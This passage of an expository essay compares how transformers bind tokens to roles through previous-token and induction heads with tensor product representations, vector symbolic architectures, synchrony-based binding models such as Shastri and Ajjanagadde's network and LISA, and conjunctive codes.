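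The second condition is harder to meet. Some 50,000 learned embeddings will normally span all 768 dimensions, so any vector that $M$ writes is also a weighted combination of embeddings, and no linear map can cancel every possible current token while preserving the previous one. Unbinding in a real model can therefore only be approximate. It can still work well, because the residual stream holds one current token at a time rather than an arbitrary combination of thousands. If $M e(b)$ is nearly orthogonal to $e(a)$ for most pairs of tokens, as with the random matrices of Bietti and colleagues, interference from the current token stays small.

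The induction head can also tolerate fairly strong contamination from the current token. Suppose the text is the longer "the cat sat on the mat . the cat", and the head's keys contain the previous token at strength 1 and the current token at strength 0.6, as in the contaminated example. The query "cat" then scores 1 at "sat", which is correct, and 0.6 at the first "cat", one position too early. If the head multiplies its scores by 20 before the softmax, "sat" still receives about 3,000 times the attention weight of that "cat". The softmax therefore suppresses much of the interference that dual vectors remove in Smolensky's scheme.

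Diffuse attention causes a problem that no choice of $U$ can solve. If the head at "on" attends partly to "cat" as well as to "sat", it writes both tokens through the same map, so even perfect unbinding returns a blend of the two. Smolensky's theorem assumes one filler per role, but here the role has several.

The head also differs from Smolensky's binding network. That network has one group of units for the role, another for the filler, and a third that multiplies their activities. It can bind any filler to any role by setting the activity patterns in the first two groups. In an attention head, training has built the role into the weights, so the text determines which token the head copies but not which role its OV map represents.

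A tensor product also allows retrieval in the other direction, from filler to role. In the first example above, multiplying $T$ from the left by the vector for "the" gives (0, 1), the vector for "previous", which is the role that "the" fills. The residual stream has no vector for "previous" that a later component could retrieve in this way. An induction head starts from a filler, the current token, but it finds a position where that token fills one particular role.

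### The previous token as part of the role

Smolensky discusses another way to divide a string, in which each role has the form "immediately preceded by $x$". At position 2, the filler is "cat" and its role is "preceded by 'the'". If the role vector is the embedding of the preceding token, the binding is the tensor product of the two tokens' embeddings, $e(\text{cat}) \otimes e(\text{the})$.

This division has an advantage when several pairs are added into one vector. Consider "on", which follows "sat", and "mat", which follows "the". With the roles "current" and "previous", the sum for the two pairs is

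$$e(\text{on}) + M e(\text{sat}) + e(\text{mat}) + M e(\text{the})$$

The sum would be the same if "on" followed "the" and "mat" followed "sat". Roles defined by neighbours avoid this ambiguity, since $e(\text{on}) \otimes e(\text{sat}) + e(\text{mat}) \otimes e(\text{the})$ changes when the neighbours are swapped.

A transformer mostly avoids ambiguity about which token preceded which by keeping a separate vector for each position. But the ambiguity returns if a later head attends equally to "on" and "mat" and averages their vectors. To preserve the pairs, each vector would need a component that depends jointly on the current and previous tokens. A previous-token head doesn't supply this, since it adds a linear function of the previous token to a vector that already contains the current one. An MLP could, because it applies a nonlinear function to the sum.

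### Why a good fit proves little

Take any scheme that represents a structure as $z = \sum_i R_i f_i$, where each $R_i$ is a linear map that keeps fillers distinguishable and the ranges of the maps are independent. Give role $i$ a vector $r_i$ with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Now define a linear map $L$ by

$$L(f \otimes r_i) = R_i f$$

Every grid is a sum of terms $f \otimes r_i$ in exactly one way, so this determines $L$ completely. Applying it to the tensor product representation gives

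$$L\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) = \sum_i R_i f_i = z$$

So $z$ is a linear image of a tensor product representation, and it contains the same information because the two assumptions ensure that $L$ loses no information. The argument holds regardless of how the maps $R_i$ came about, and any other linearly independent set of role vectors would also work with a different $L$. A previous-token head that meets the two conditions therefore fits the tensor product form automatically, and no measurement of its output can identify a unique role vector for "previous".

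A good fit shows that each filler makes its own additive contribution, which depends on its role. The fit would be poor if the vector for "cat" after "the" had a large component found only with that pair. What else a good fit shows depends on how many dimensions the fitted filler vectors have. With enough dimensions, they could hold an unrelated table of outputs for each role. For 50,000 tokens, two roles and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, such tables contain 76.8 million numbers. If both roles instead draw on the same 64-dimensional filler vectors, about 3.3 million numbers are enough. A close fit with these smaller vectors would be good evidence that the roles share a code for tokens, provided that each role also needed about 64 dimensions when fitted alone. Otherwise, each role could be using its own part of the filler vector.

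The tensor product makes a more specific prediction when there are more roles than role dimensions. Imagine seven roles, from "one token back" to "seven tokens back", with role vectors of only three dimensions. Each role map must then be a weighted sum of the same three matrices:

$$R_i = r_{i1} A_1 + r_{i2} A_2 + r_{i3} A_3$$

Seven unrelated copying heads would fail this test. But a model that passed it could not unbind exactly, because seven role vectors in three dimensions can't be linearly independent. When the roles are linearly independent, the tensor product allows exact unbinding but doesn't restrict how the role maps relate to one another. With only "current" and "previous" to compare, there is no such restriction to test.

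### A hand-built register for the previous symbol

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) give the fullest application of the tensor product framework to transformers in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. They treat the residual stream at each position as a set of variables. Each variable has its own subspace, and the vector within that subspace gives its value. They wrote programs in a symbolic language and compiled them, without any training, into the weights of a modified transformer that has no MLPs and attends to exactly one position at a time. They emphasise that the work is about what transformers can compute, not what they learn.

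The network has to infer a pattern from one example and apply it to new symbols. In one task, the example turns "B C V D E" into "D E V B C", and the network must rearrange "F G V J K L" in the same way, into "J K L V F G". After producing "J", it has to find "J" in the original string and copy the symbol after it, "K". Smolensky and colleagues point out that an induction head performs this same operation. Their network likewise depends on an earlier layer that stores the preceding symbol at every position in a variable $s^*$, where $s^*[n] = s[n-1]$.

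The weights of the copying layer are completely known. The query at position $N$ contains the number $N-1$, and the key at position $n$ contains $n$, so each position attends to the one before it. The value at position $n$ contains the symbol at that position, assigned to the variable $s^*$. For "the cat sat on the mat . the", the query at position 2 is 1, which matches the key at position 1, so the layer places "the" in the previous-symbol register at "cat".

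In the software that accompanied the 2024 version of the paper, the state at each position had 41 registers of 96 units each. The part of the value matrix that copies the symbol is an identity matrix from the symbol register to the previous-symbol register. The word "the" therefore has the same pattern of activity in both registers, and only its location marks it as the previous symbol.

The construction doesn't depend on separate registers. In an appendix, Smolensky and colleagues show that it also works with role vectors that spread over all the units, if those vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The proof uses the rule for the dot product of two tensor products:

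$$(f \otimes r) \cdot (f' \otimes r') = (f \cdot f')\,(r \cdot r')$$

In tensor product terms, the induction head's query at the second "cat" is cat ⊗ previous, and its key at "sat" is sat ⊗ current + cat ⊗ previous. The first term of the key adds nothing to the score because "previous" and "current" are at right angles, and the second term adds 1. On this description, the query binds the current token to the role of previous token, and the head attends to a position whose key already contains the same binding. Smolensky and colleagues conclude that a trained transformer could well be doing something similar with distributed vectors.

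Smolensky and colleagues' own experiments give some reason for doubt. Their compiled network answered the first 1,000 prompts correctly in each of four test sets, including sets with unfamiliar symbols and longer strings. The three transformers they trained on the task got 86% to nearly 100% right on new prompts of the familiar kind, but less than 1% when the strings consisted of symbols that had appeared in training only in one-symbol copying exercises. A general previous-symbol register should work for any symbol, so these transformers had probably learned something narrower. The test isn't decisive, because they had little chance to learn useful embeddings for the rare symbols, which could cause the same failure.

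Smolensky and colleagues propose several tests for trained models but leave them to future work. One test looks for heads whose attention follows the pattern of a compiled layer. For the copying layer, this only finds previous-token heads, which researchers already know how to identify. Another test uses a method called Discover, which fits a model's internal vectors with a tensor product representation followed by a linear map. Discover learns the role vectors, filler vectors and linear map together, so one could object that it achieves a good fit too easily.

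Discover is more informative when researchers use the fitted representation to change what the model does. In earlier work, Soulos and colleagues (2020) studied a recurrent network that translated commands such as "jump twice after run left" into actions. They subtracted the contribution of "twice" from the network's encoding and added the contribution that "thrice" would have made. The output changed to the correct actions for "jump thrice after run left". For the previous-token head, the equivalent edit would swap the stored "cat" and "mat". A successful swap wouldn't favour the tensor product over other additive codes, since the same edit should work for all of them.

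Another proposal is to search the weights for blocks that act as rotations or reflections, preserving lengths and angles. These would be the distributed counterpart of the identity matrix in the compiled network. The argument about linear images doesn't guarantee that such blocks exist, because a map can keep every token distinguishable and still distort the similarities between them. If a head's OV map preserved angles on the 64 dimensions it reads, it would stretch all of them by the same factor. "Cat" and "cats" would then be exactly as similar in the record of the previous token as they are in those 64 dimensions of the current token. A head could fail this test and still support induction, so a positive result would be more informative than a negative one.

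### Other binding operations

Tensor products quickly become large. Binding a filler with 768 entries to a role with 768 entries gives a grid of 589,824. Vector symbolic architectures are a family of schemes that avoid this growth by keeping everything at the size of the original vectors. Tony Plate's version from the 1990s, holographic reduced representations, binds by circular convolution:

$$(r \circledast f)_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} r_j\, f_{(k-j) \bmod n}$$

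Each entry of the result is the sum of $n$ of the $n^2$ products in the tensor product grid. When $n = 3$, for example, the first entry is $r_0 f_0 + r_1 f_2 + r_2 f_1$. Because of this compression, unbinding normally returns a noisy version of the filler, so the system has to compare it with its stored vectors and choose the closest.

An even simpler operation multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses this in every layer of a transformer to approximate the tensor product. For each token, the model forms a role vector by mixing vectors from a learned dictionary, multiplies the attention output by it, and adds the result to the unmultiplied output. The model therefore computes the role from the text, whereas a previous-token head in an ordinary transformer always uses the same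 role.

All these operations are linear in the filler once the role is fixed, so each reduces to multiplication by a matrix:

| Scheme | Matrix that binds a filler to a fixed role |
|---|---|
| Tensor product | Scaled identity matrices stacked on top of each other |
| Circular convolution | Square matrix in which each row is the row above shifted by one place |
| Entry-by-entry product | Diagonal matrix |
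| Role-specific matrices | Any matrix chosen for that role |
| Previous-token head | Learned matrix of low rank |

*Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, by Gallant and Okaywe, describes the fourth scheme, which binds by matrix multiplication, and shows that the entries of the matrix can be random. This is perhaps the closest match to a previous-token head. It needs no role vector, and its result has the same size as the filler, so the sum fits in a residual stream. The main difference is that training shapes the OV map, which keeps only the directions that the head reads. Because random matrices work, many different matrices can bind, which makes it less surprising that a model could learn to do so.

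For a single head, matrix binding describes everything the tensor product does, and it doesn't require a role vector that nobody could identify. The tensor product becomes the more useful description if the maps for several roles turn out to share components. Smolensky and colleagues expect that vector symbolic architectures might work as well in their transformer, as long as the network can match and change values accurately enough.

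### Is the binding in attention itself?

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, instead places the binding between keys, which he treats as roles, and values, which he treats as fillers. Each position then contributes a role-filler pair, a query is a cue for a role, and the attention weights perform soft unbinding. The residual stream adds up the results of many heads. He presents this as a conceptual synthesis and applies it to attention in general, with syntactic roles such as subject and object among his examples.

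There is a good mathematical basis for part of this account. Leave out the softmax, and a head with query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ computes

$$\sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j \otimes k_j\Big) q$$

The bracket on the right is a tensor product representation with values as fillers and keys as roles. Multiplying it by the query is dot-product unbinding. The softmax then reduces the intrusions, as it did for the induction head's contaminated keys.

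Dhayalkar expects the comparison to hold best when keys are nearly orthogonal and attention is concentrated on a few positions. He also lists ways real models fall short, such as heads with several functions and attention spread over many tokens. A precise previous-token head is one of the more favourable cases. At position 2, its query matches the key for position 1, so the head retrieves the value "the".

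But this makes the previous-token head an unbinding device, which takes a pairing of position 1 with "the" and extracts "the". Its output is a weighted sum of values and does not include the key that selected them. Suppose a second head attends two tokens back and has the same OV map. At "sat", one head would write $M e(\text{cat})$ and the other $M e(\text{the})$, and their sum would not show which word came immediately before. The previous-token head needs a separate OV map to mark the token it selects as the previous one. Dhayalkar's account therefore explains how the head finds the filler better than it explains how the head records the role.

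Smolensky's account fits the induction head more directly. At "sat", the key comes from the stored "cat" and the value from "sat", so "cat" is the role and "sat" is the filler. "Cat" was the filler for the previous-token head, but the two assignments are compatible because Smolensky explicitly allows a value bound to one variable to serve as a variable itself. The previous-token head binds "cat" to the role "previous" by applying a matrix to it, but no such operation joins "cat" to "sat". The induction head can use "cat" to retrieve "sat" only because both are in the residual stream of the same position.

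## How does it compare with binding by synchronous firing?

Theories of binding by synchrony hold that two active units are bound when they fire at the same moment. A transformer has no firing times, but it groups information in a similar way, by writing it into the residual stream at the same position. When a previous-token head writes "preceded by 'the'" at the position of "cat", the shared position groups the two words but doesn't determine which is the current token and which is the previous one. The model distinguishes them by the subspace each one occupies.

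### Firing time as a label

*The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (von der Malsburg, 1981) proposes that the fine timing of brain cells' signals expresses relations between active cells, such as their representing parts of the same object. In the standard picture, a cell's firing rate shows how strongly some feature is present. Von der Malsburg argued that this picture offers no way to express such relations.

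Synchronous firing would keep a red apple and a green pear apart by having the cells for "red" and "apple" fire together, and those for "green" and "pear" fire together a few milliseconds later. If "green" fires with "apple" and "red" with "pear" instead, the cells represent a green apple and a red pear, although every cell fires as often as before. A cell can join one group now and another a moment later, so the brain doesn't need a separate cell for each combination.

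Von der Malsburg also proposed that correlations between cells' firing rapidly switch the synapses connecting them between a conducting and a non-conducting state. This resembles attention, because an attention weight is also a temporary connection whose strength depends on how well two signals match, although a transformer compares a query with a key instead of two firing patterns.

### "John gave Mary a book"

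Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, turned the idea into a network that draws inferences. It has one node for each person or thing and one for each role in each relation. The relation "give" has three roles: giver, recipient and object given. Every active node fires one pulse per cycle. Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggest a cycle of 10 milliseconds and a pulse of 1 millisecond.

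To represent the fact "John gave Mary Book1", the nodes for John, Mary and Book1 fire in three different time slots of the cycle. The giver node fires in John's slot, the recipient node in Mary's, and the given-object node in Book1's. It doesn't matter which slot each one has, as long as the three differ.

The network also contains the rule that whoever receives an object owns it. The rule consists of two connections, one from "recipient" to "owner" and one from "object given" to "object owned". A node fires in step with the node that drives it, so one cycle later the owner node is firing in Mary's slot. A second rule, that owners can sell what they own, takes another cycle:

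| Slot | At the start | Added after one cycle | Added after two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John, giver | – | – |
| 2 | Mary, recipient | owner | potential seller |
| 3 | Book1, object given | object owned | object for sale |

After about 20 milliseconds, the network represents that Mary owns Book1 and can sell it. The time depends on the length of the chain of rules, not on how many rules the network stores, because all the rules can operate at once.

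The owner node only began firing in Mary's time slot, and no information about her moved along the connections. Anything else that fires in that slot is available as information about the owner. A previous-token head instead moves a copy of the token itself, and later components that read the record get only what the head copied.

The network also needs a way to read its bindings. A detector for the stored fact "John gave Mary Book1" receives a steady input from "give", and each role node interrupts this input when it fires, unless the right filler fires at the same time. The detector becomes active only after a full cycle without interruption, so it responds if John is the giver but not if Mary is. Each stored fact needs its own detector, whereas one induction head can match any token with its earlier occurrence.

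### Taking turns in LISA

LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies) is a model of how people find and use analogies. Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, designed it so that each person and each role is a pattern over many shared units. Sally, for example, might be "human", "adult" and "female", plus features of her own. The model represents "Sally loves Tom" as follows:

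1. A unit for the whole proposition excites two units below it, one for Sally as lover and one for Tom as beloved.
2. These two inhibit each other. Random noise gives one of them an advantage, and it silences the other.
3. If Sally-as-lover wins, it activates the units for "Sally" and "lover", and these activate their features. All of them are now active together.
4. After a short time an inhibitory unit silences Sally-as-lover, and Tom-as-beloved takes its turn.

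To represent "Sally loves Tom", the features of Sally and "lover" fire together, alternating with those of Tom and "beloved". *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally-plausible Cognitive Architecture* (Hummel and Holyoak, 2003) explains that "Tom loves Sally" uses the same features with the partners exchanged. The model also has units that combine role and filler, but they serve mainly to store the proposition in long-term memory. A binding by synchrony lasts only while its units are active.

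Shastri and Ajjanagadde's model gives one time slot to each entity, so Mary can be recipient, owner and potential seller in a single slot, while LISA gives one slot to each pair of role and filler. LISA can't put two of a person's roles in the same slot because it represents roles as patterns over shared features. If John loves Mary and Sam hates John, activating "lover" and "hated" together would blend the two roles. LISA therefore processes propositions one at a time by default. Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network avoids this blending because each role has its own node, but its nodes for "lover" and "admirer" would have nothing in common.

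### How many bindings fit into one cycle?

Both models have a limit that follows from timing. If a cycle lasts $T$ milliseconds and signals must be $w$ milliseconds apart to count as separate, the number of slots is about

$$N \approx \frac{T}{w}$$

Shastri (1992), in *Neurally Motivated Constraints on the Working Memory Capacity of a Production System*, revised the original values after experiments on the visual cortex of cats. The cycles in those recordings lasted between 12 and 28 milliseconds, and he used the longest. The resulting estimates are:

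| Estimate | Cycle (ms) | Slot width (ms) | Entities at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shastri and Ajjanagadde, ideal timing | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Shastri and Ajjanagadde, with noise | 10 | – | about 7 |
| Shastri, little interference | 28 | 6 | about 5 |
| Shastri, narrower slots | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Shastri, upper bound | 28 | 3 | about 10 |

Hummel and Holyoak estimate four to six slots, also from recordings in cats and monkeys. In LISA, however, each slot holds a role-filler pair rather than an entity.

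Shastri found it remarkable that his bound was so close to seven plus or minus two, the classic estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. But the slot width is so uncertain that plausible values give bounds from five to ten, which makes the match less impressive. He also warns against equating the memory in his model, which supports fast automatic inference, with the memory people use to repeat a list. Still, having a limit makes the theory more plausible as psychology. Hummel and Holyoak point out that earlier models of analogy could handle problems of almost any size, which people can't.

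Fitting more entities into a cycle also reduces the number of connections a binding can pass through. Shastri and Ajjanagadde assume that each connection may shift a pulse by up to 5% of its width. With seven entities in a cycle of ten pulse widths, each pulse can drift by about 0.2 widths before it could overlap with its neighbour, so in the worst case a binding can pass through four connections. With five entities, the gaps are wider and the limit is ten.

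The network also can't represent two facts about the same relation at once with a single set of nodes. If John gives Mary a book while Susan gives Tom a car, John and Susan both fire with "giver", Mary and Tom both fire with "recipient", and nothing shows who gave to whom. The network therefore needs a separate copy of the "give" nodes for each fact. Shastri expects no more than about three copies, because the number of nodes for a relation grows in proportion to the number of copies, and the number for some rules grows with the square of the number of copies.

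Lange and Dyer argued that the network would run out of time slots. *Temporal synchrony, dynamic bindings, and Shruti* (online 2010) replies that they misunderstood what an entity is, and that the limited number of slots suffices. Shastri had earlier explained that "Tweety", "Tweety the canary" and "Tweety the bird" can all be active in one slot because they are one entity. This answers the objection for stories with few characters, but a text with many would still exceed the limit.

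### A position as a time slot

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, compares ways to keep several objects separate in one network. Synchrony uses a single set of features and labels each active feature with the object it belongs to. A network can instead have several slots, which are separate vectors with a common format, and put each object in its own slot. "Red" and "apple" then belong together because they are in the same vector.

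The positions of a transformer are slots in this sense. All residual streams have the same format, and every layer applies the same weights to each. In "the cat sat on the mat . the", position 2 contains "cat" and "preceded by 'the'", and position 3 contains "sat" and "preceded by 'cat'". These records don't mix, just as John's roles don't mix with Mary's when the units for each person fire at different times. But slots are assigned by position in the text, so one object may need several. "The black cat" takes up three, and other heads have to bring its parts together.

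Synchrony lets one set of units take turns at representing different things, so it saves units and uses up time. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position and uses up memory instead. This changes three properties of the bindings:

- **Duration.** A synchronous binding disappears when its units stop firing. In a model that attends only to earlier positions, the record of "cat" at "sat" stays the same however long the text becomes.
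- **Access.** The induction head compares its query with the keys at all earlier positions in one step. Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network can also apply many rules in parallel, but its time slots still follow one another within each cycle, and LISA normally activates one proposition after another.
- **Number.** A transformer adds a record with every token. GPT-2 small can hold 1,024 positions, compared with between four and ten slots in the synchrony models.

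The running example illustrates the difference in number. To represent its eight tokens by synchrony, one could use a relation "precedes" with the roles "earlier" and "later". Each of the eight occurrences would need its own time slot, which is within Shastri's upper bound but more than he estimates a network can use with little interference. The text also contains seven "precedes" facts, so the network would need seven copies of the "precedes" nodes, more than twice as many as Shastri considers plausible. With only one copy, "earlier" would fire in the first seven slots and "later" in the last seven, and the network would not record which token preceded which.

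Hummel and Holyoak claim that any realistic scheme for temporary binding has a limited capacity because it has a finite number of labels. Strictly, this is true of transformers too, since they have a finite number of positions. But the limit differs in both its reason and its size. The claim doesn't imply that a system with flexible bindings must be limited to a handful of them, as people seem to be.

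Rotary position encodings resemble synchrony more closely, because they mark positions with angles. The fastest-turning pair of numbers in a query or key usually returns to nearly the same angle after six tokens. A model with only this pair could distinguish about six positions, for much the same reason that LISA has about six time slots. A real model can distinguish more because it combines many pairs that turn at different speeds. But these angles only help heads find positions, and the contents of a position belong together because they are in one vector.

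### Why position alone isn't enough

A synchrony model could use one time slot for each position and a single set of word units. For the text "the cat", the units for "the" and "cat" would both be active in slot 2, but "cat the" would activate the same two units in that slot. Adding units for "current" and "previous" wouldn't help, because all four units would fire together and nothing would bind "the" to "previous".

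LISA could solve it with two time slots, one for "the" with "previous" and another for "cat" with "current". But then it would need something else to show that both pairs belong to position 2, as its proposition units do for the two halves of "Sally loves Tom".

A transformer combines two forms of binding. It stores both words in one residual stream, which binds "cat" to "preceded by 'the'" by location. Within that stream, the words occupy different subspaces, and the subspace that holds "the" binds it to the role "previous token".

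The induction head relies on both binding by subspace and binding by location. It uses the first to find "cat" in the previous-token subspace at position 3, and the second to copy "sat" from the same position. If "cat" had been recorded in the right subspace but at the wrong position, the head would have copied the wrong word.

Using subspaces to separate roles limits capacity, much as synchrony does. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each writing to a 64-dimensional subspace, but the 768 dimensions at each position have room for only twelve such subspaces that are completely separate. Twelve isn't a strict maximum, because heads can share directions if they write at different positions or if later components tolerate some interference. Still, the model has room for far fewer roles at one position than it has for positions.

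### Is synchrony what the brain uses?

*Synchrony Unbound* (Shadlen and Movshon, 1999) is a detailed critique of synchrony as an account of vision. Its first objection is that synchrony describes how the brain might signal a binding but not how it computes the binding. For example, when several arrows overlap in a picture, two line segments of the same colour may lie along one straight line and still belong to different arrows. The brain has to determine which segments go together before the right cells can fire in step.

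They also ask which cells would read the signal. If special cells respond when particular inputs coincide, each of those cells represents a combination of inputs, and the theory was supposed to make such cells unnecessary.

Another difficulty is that spikes can arrive close together by chance. Shadlen and Movshon consider a cell with ten inputs, each of which fires at random ten times per second. Three other spikes follow a given input spike within 5 milliseconds only 1.4% of the time, so four spikes that close together would be a useful signal. But they estimate that a cell in the cortex receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it sends. If 300 arrive over 100 milliseconds, a 5-millisecond window contains 15 on average, even without coordination.

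A narrower window would reduce chance coincidences, but Shadlen and Movshon doubt that cortical cells can detect coincidences at the scale of a millisecond, and they add that experiments typically report synchrony within 10 to 20 milliseconds. This is also a serious problem for the capacity estimates, because a 28-millisecond cycle would have room for only two 10-millisecond slots, too few for the three entities in "John gave Mary a book".

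Defenders answered some of these objections. Shastri cites recordings in which most synchronised signals were less than 3 milliseconds apart, which would support his narrower slots. Early evidence came from anaesthetised cats, but Kreiter and Singer later found synchronised responses in awake monkeys that changed with the stimulus. *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999) defends the narrower claim that timing may solve at least some binding problems. None of these answers explains how the brain computes which features belong together.

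*Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping?* (2005) reports a later, direct test of the theory on visual grouping, the case it was meant to explain. The experiment used partly hidden objects and recorded from a wider range of cell pairs than earlier work, in a visual area that responds to motion. Synchrony depended little on whether the features belonged to the same object. This counts against synchrony as a general mechanism of visual grouping, though it doesn't exclude synchrony elsewhere in the brain or for other purposes.

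Hummel and Holyoak's models depend less on synchrony than the theory of vision does. Hummel and Holyoak say that they are not committed to synchrony and that another label could serve the same purpose, provided that it doesn't depend on how active a unit is. Position in a transformer meets this condition, because a vector can be moved to another position without changing any of its entries.

### Which objections apply to transformers?

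Transformers have no direct equivalent of neurons firing together by chance, because positions are exact and two vectors don't end up in the same residual stream by accident. But a shared position can still mislead. Diffuse attention can leave a faint record of "cat" at "on", for example, and later heads may also use a position to store information about the whole sentence. Information in the residual stream at "on" therefore isn't guaranteed to be about "on", so later components that read it also have to rely on which subspace it is in.

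The objection about readers is much weaker for transformers, because an induction head uses the same weights for nearly any token and so doesn't need a component that represents "'sat' after 'cat'".

The first objection, that a label doesn't explain how the system works out what belongs together, applies only in part. A previous-token head computes its own bindings from the text, which is more than the two synchrony models do. Shastri and Ajjanagadde leave open how a sentence would set up the first time slots, and LISA is given its propositions ready-made. But adjacency is easy to compute. In "Jerry, as everyone knows, loves Paul", the token before "loves" is a comma, so a previous-token head would record the comma there. Finding the lover requires other heads that respond to grammar or meaning, and being able to store the answer in a subspace doesn't explain how they find it.

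## Are role and filler kept separate, or fused into one code?

In "the cat sat on the mat . the", the vector at "cat" depends on both "cat" and "the", but that alone doesn't make it a binding. A conjunctive code, with one arbitrary pattern for "cat after 'the'" and another for "mat after 'the'", would also depend on both words, but no part of it would represent "the". A simple previous-token head, by contrast, adds a part that represents "the". In large models, later layers often add fused codes as well, and the separate record of the previous token seems to fade when several tokens make up one word.

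### Sound triples and the past tense

The best-known conjunctive code comes from Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the English past tense (1986), a network that learned to turn the sound of "walk" into the sound of "walked". It encoded each sound together with its two neighbours, so that it could represent the order of sounds without numbering their positions. "Cat" became the set {#ka, kat, at#}, where # marks the edge of a word.

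Pinker and Prince (1988) criticized this code. "Slit" becomes {#sl, sli, lit, it#} and "silt" becomes {#si, sil, ilt, lt#}, so the two words share no triples although they contain the same four sounds. The code also gives some different words the same representation, such as "algal" and "algalgal" in an Australian language, which consist of the same triples.

Rumelhart and McClelland had reduced the problem by having units represent triples of sound features instead of whole sounds. Similar verbs then activated many of the same units, so the model could treat a new verb like the familiar ones it resembled. For some new verbs it still produced nonsense, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

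A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. If each pair had an unrelated pattern, an induction head would have to learn which query matches each pair, and it would learn nothing about pairs that never occurred in training. Separate codes for the current and the previous token need only 100,000 patterns. Elhage and colleagues' induction heads attended correctly in sequences of random tokens. The model had probably never seen most of the adjacent pairs in those sequences, so memorised pairs can't explain the heads' behaviour.

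*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the philosopher Gareth Evans's test for this difference. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, which allow 100 sentences, a speaker could know 20 words and a rule for combining them, or could have memorised 100 separate meanings. The test is to teach the speaker one sentence with a new name and see whether they understand that name with the other predicates.

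*The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* (Holyoak and Hummel, 2000) describes a story-comprehension network by St. John that failed a similar test. St. John trained it on a million short texts in which someone decided to go somewhere and then drove there. When a new text began with George deciding to go to the airport, the network typically had him drive to the restaurant or the beach, destinations from its training. It had learned particular trips but not the rule that people drive to the place they have chosen.

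### What role-filler independence requires

Holyoak and Hummel require a binding to be independent of the things it binds. In the written formula loves(John, Mary), the first place marks the lover, and moving "John" to the second place makes him the beloved without changing the symbol "John". A conjunctive code fails this requirement because it uses different patterns for John as lover and John as beloved.

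They argue that tensor products fail it too. The similarity of two bindings, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is the product of two similarities:

$$\cos(f \otimes r,\; f' \otimes r') = \cos(f, f')\,\cos(r, r')$$

Suppose that John runs in one sentence and eats in another, and that the role vectors for runner and eater are at right angles. If binding multiplies the role and filler vectors, the two bindings have zero similarity, although John is the same person in both. Binding by synchrony avoids this because the same units represent John whichever role units they fire with. Mathematically, it adds the role and filler vectors, so a shared filler always contributes to the similarity.

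People's judgements seem to follow the additive pattern. *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* reports, for example, that people judged "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin" to be similar, even though they judged a cactus and a penguin dissimilar in isolation. With a tensor product, the shared role can't raise the similarity above that of the two fillers.

For the record at "cat", independence could fail in two ways. The model might represent "the" differently when it precedes "cat" and when it precedes "mat", or it might represent "the" differently as a previous token and as a current token. A small calculation separates these possibilities. Suppose that all vectors have length one, that the embeddings of "cat" and "mat" have a cosine of 0.3, and that all other vectors, including those that the OV map $M$ produces, are at right angles. The similarity to "cat after 'the'" is then:

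| Compared with | Unrelated pattern per pair | Tensor product of the two tokens | Current token plus previous-token record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mat" after "the" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| "cat" after "a" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "the" after "cat" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head adds its record to the residual stream, so a shared neighbour makes two positions similar, just as shared fuzziness makes a cactus and a penguin similar. But Holyoak and Hummel object to the zero at the bottom of the last column. Both cases contain "the" and "cat", yet the similarity is zero because $e(\text{cat})$ and $M e(\text{cat})$ have nothing in common.

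A defender of tensor products can reply that linear unbinding recovers the same filler vector from every role. Holyoak and Hummel anticipate a related reply, that the original vectors can carry the similarities while the tensor carries only the binding. They answer that even the original vectors change with the role. In the three-way product loves ⊗ John ⊗ Mary, John occupies one set of units as lover and another as beloved. Their objection applies to the three-way product but not to Smolensky's sum of filler–role pairs, which draws every filler from one shared set of vectors.

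The same reply works for a previous-token head if a later head can undo $M$, as the induction heads that Scherlis described roughly do. "Cat" then leads to the same result whether a component reads it as the current token or recovers it from the record. But every component that uses the record needs weights to recover it. Suppose a neuron in an MLP responds to animals by reading the ordinary embedding directions. It will respond at "cat" but not at "sat", where the model has recorded "cat" as the previous token. So what the model has learned about animals doesn't automatically carry over to the previous-token role. This is a milder form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about "Mary-actor" and "Mary-patient".

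Psychologists have had a similar dispute about memory for lists. In most recent models of short-term memory, the same unit represents the letter A wherever it appears in a list, and a temporary binding records its position. Botvinick and Plaut's network (2006) instead codes letter and position together, a design that *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models* criticises. A transformer's record of a previous token lies between these two designs. Its pattern differs from the token's ordinary pattern, but the same map relates the two patterns for every token.

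### Does the record of "the" depend on the next word?

If the head gives "the" the same attention weight $a$ in the texts "the cat" and "the mat", the record of "the" at position 2 is $a M x_1$ in both, so it doesn't depend on the second word. This is because the OV map takes only $x_1$ as its input, and $x_1$ can't depend on the second word, since position 1 receives no information from later positions.

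This doesn't require the OV map to be linear, since any fixed function of $x_1$ would give the same result. But linearity ensures that the attention weight changes the record's strength but not its direction, and that a token's contribution doesn't depend on what else the head copies.

In practice the attention weight does depend on both words. If the head gives "the" a weight of 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 goes to the current token, it writes

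$$0.6\,M e(\text{the}) + 0.4\,M e(\text{cat})$$

in the first text, and the same with "mat" in the second. If the three outputs of $M$ are at right angles and equally long, the cosine between the two writes is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it rises to 0.99. Diffuse attention therefore makes the total write depend on the next word, although the part that comes from "the" keeps its direction.

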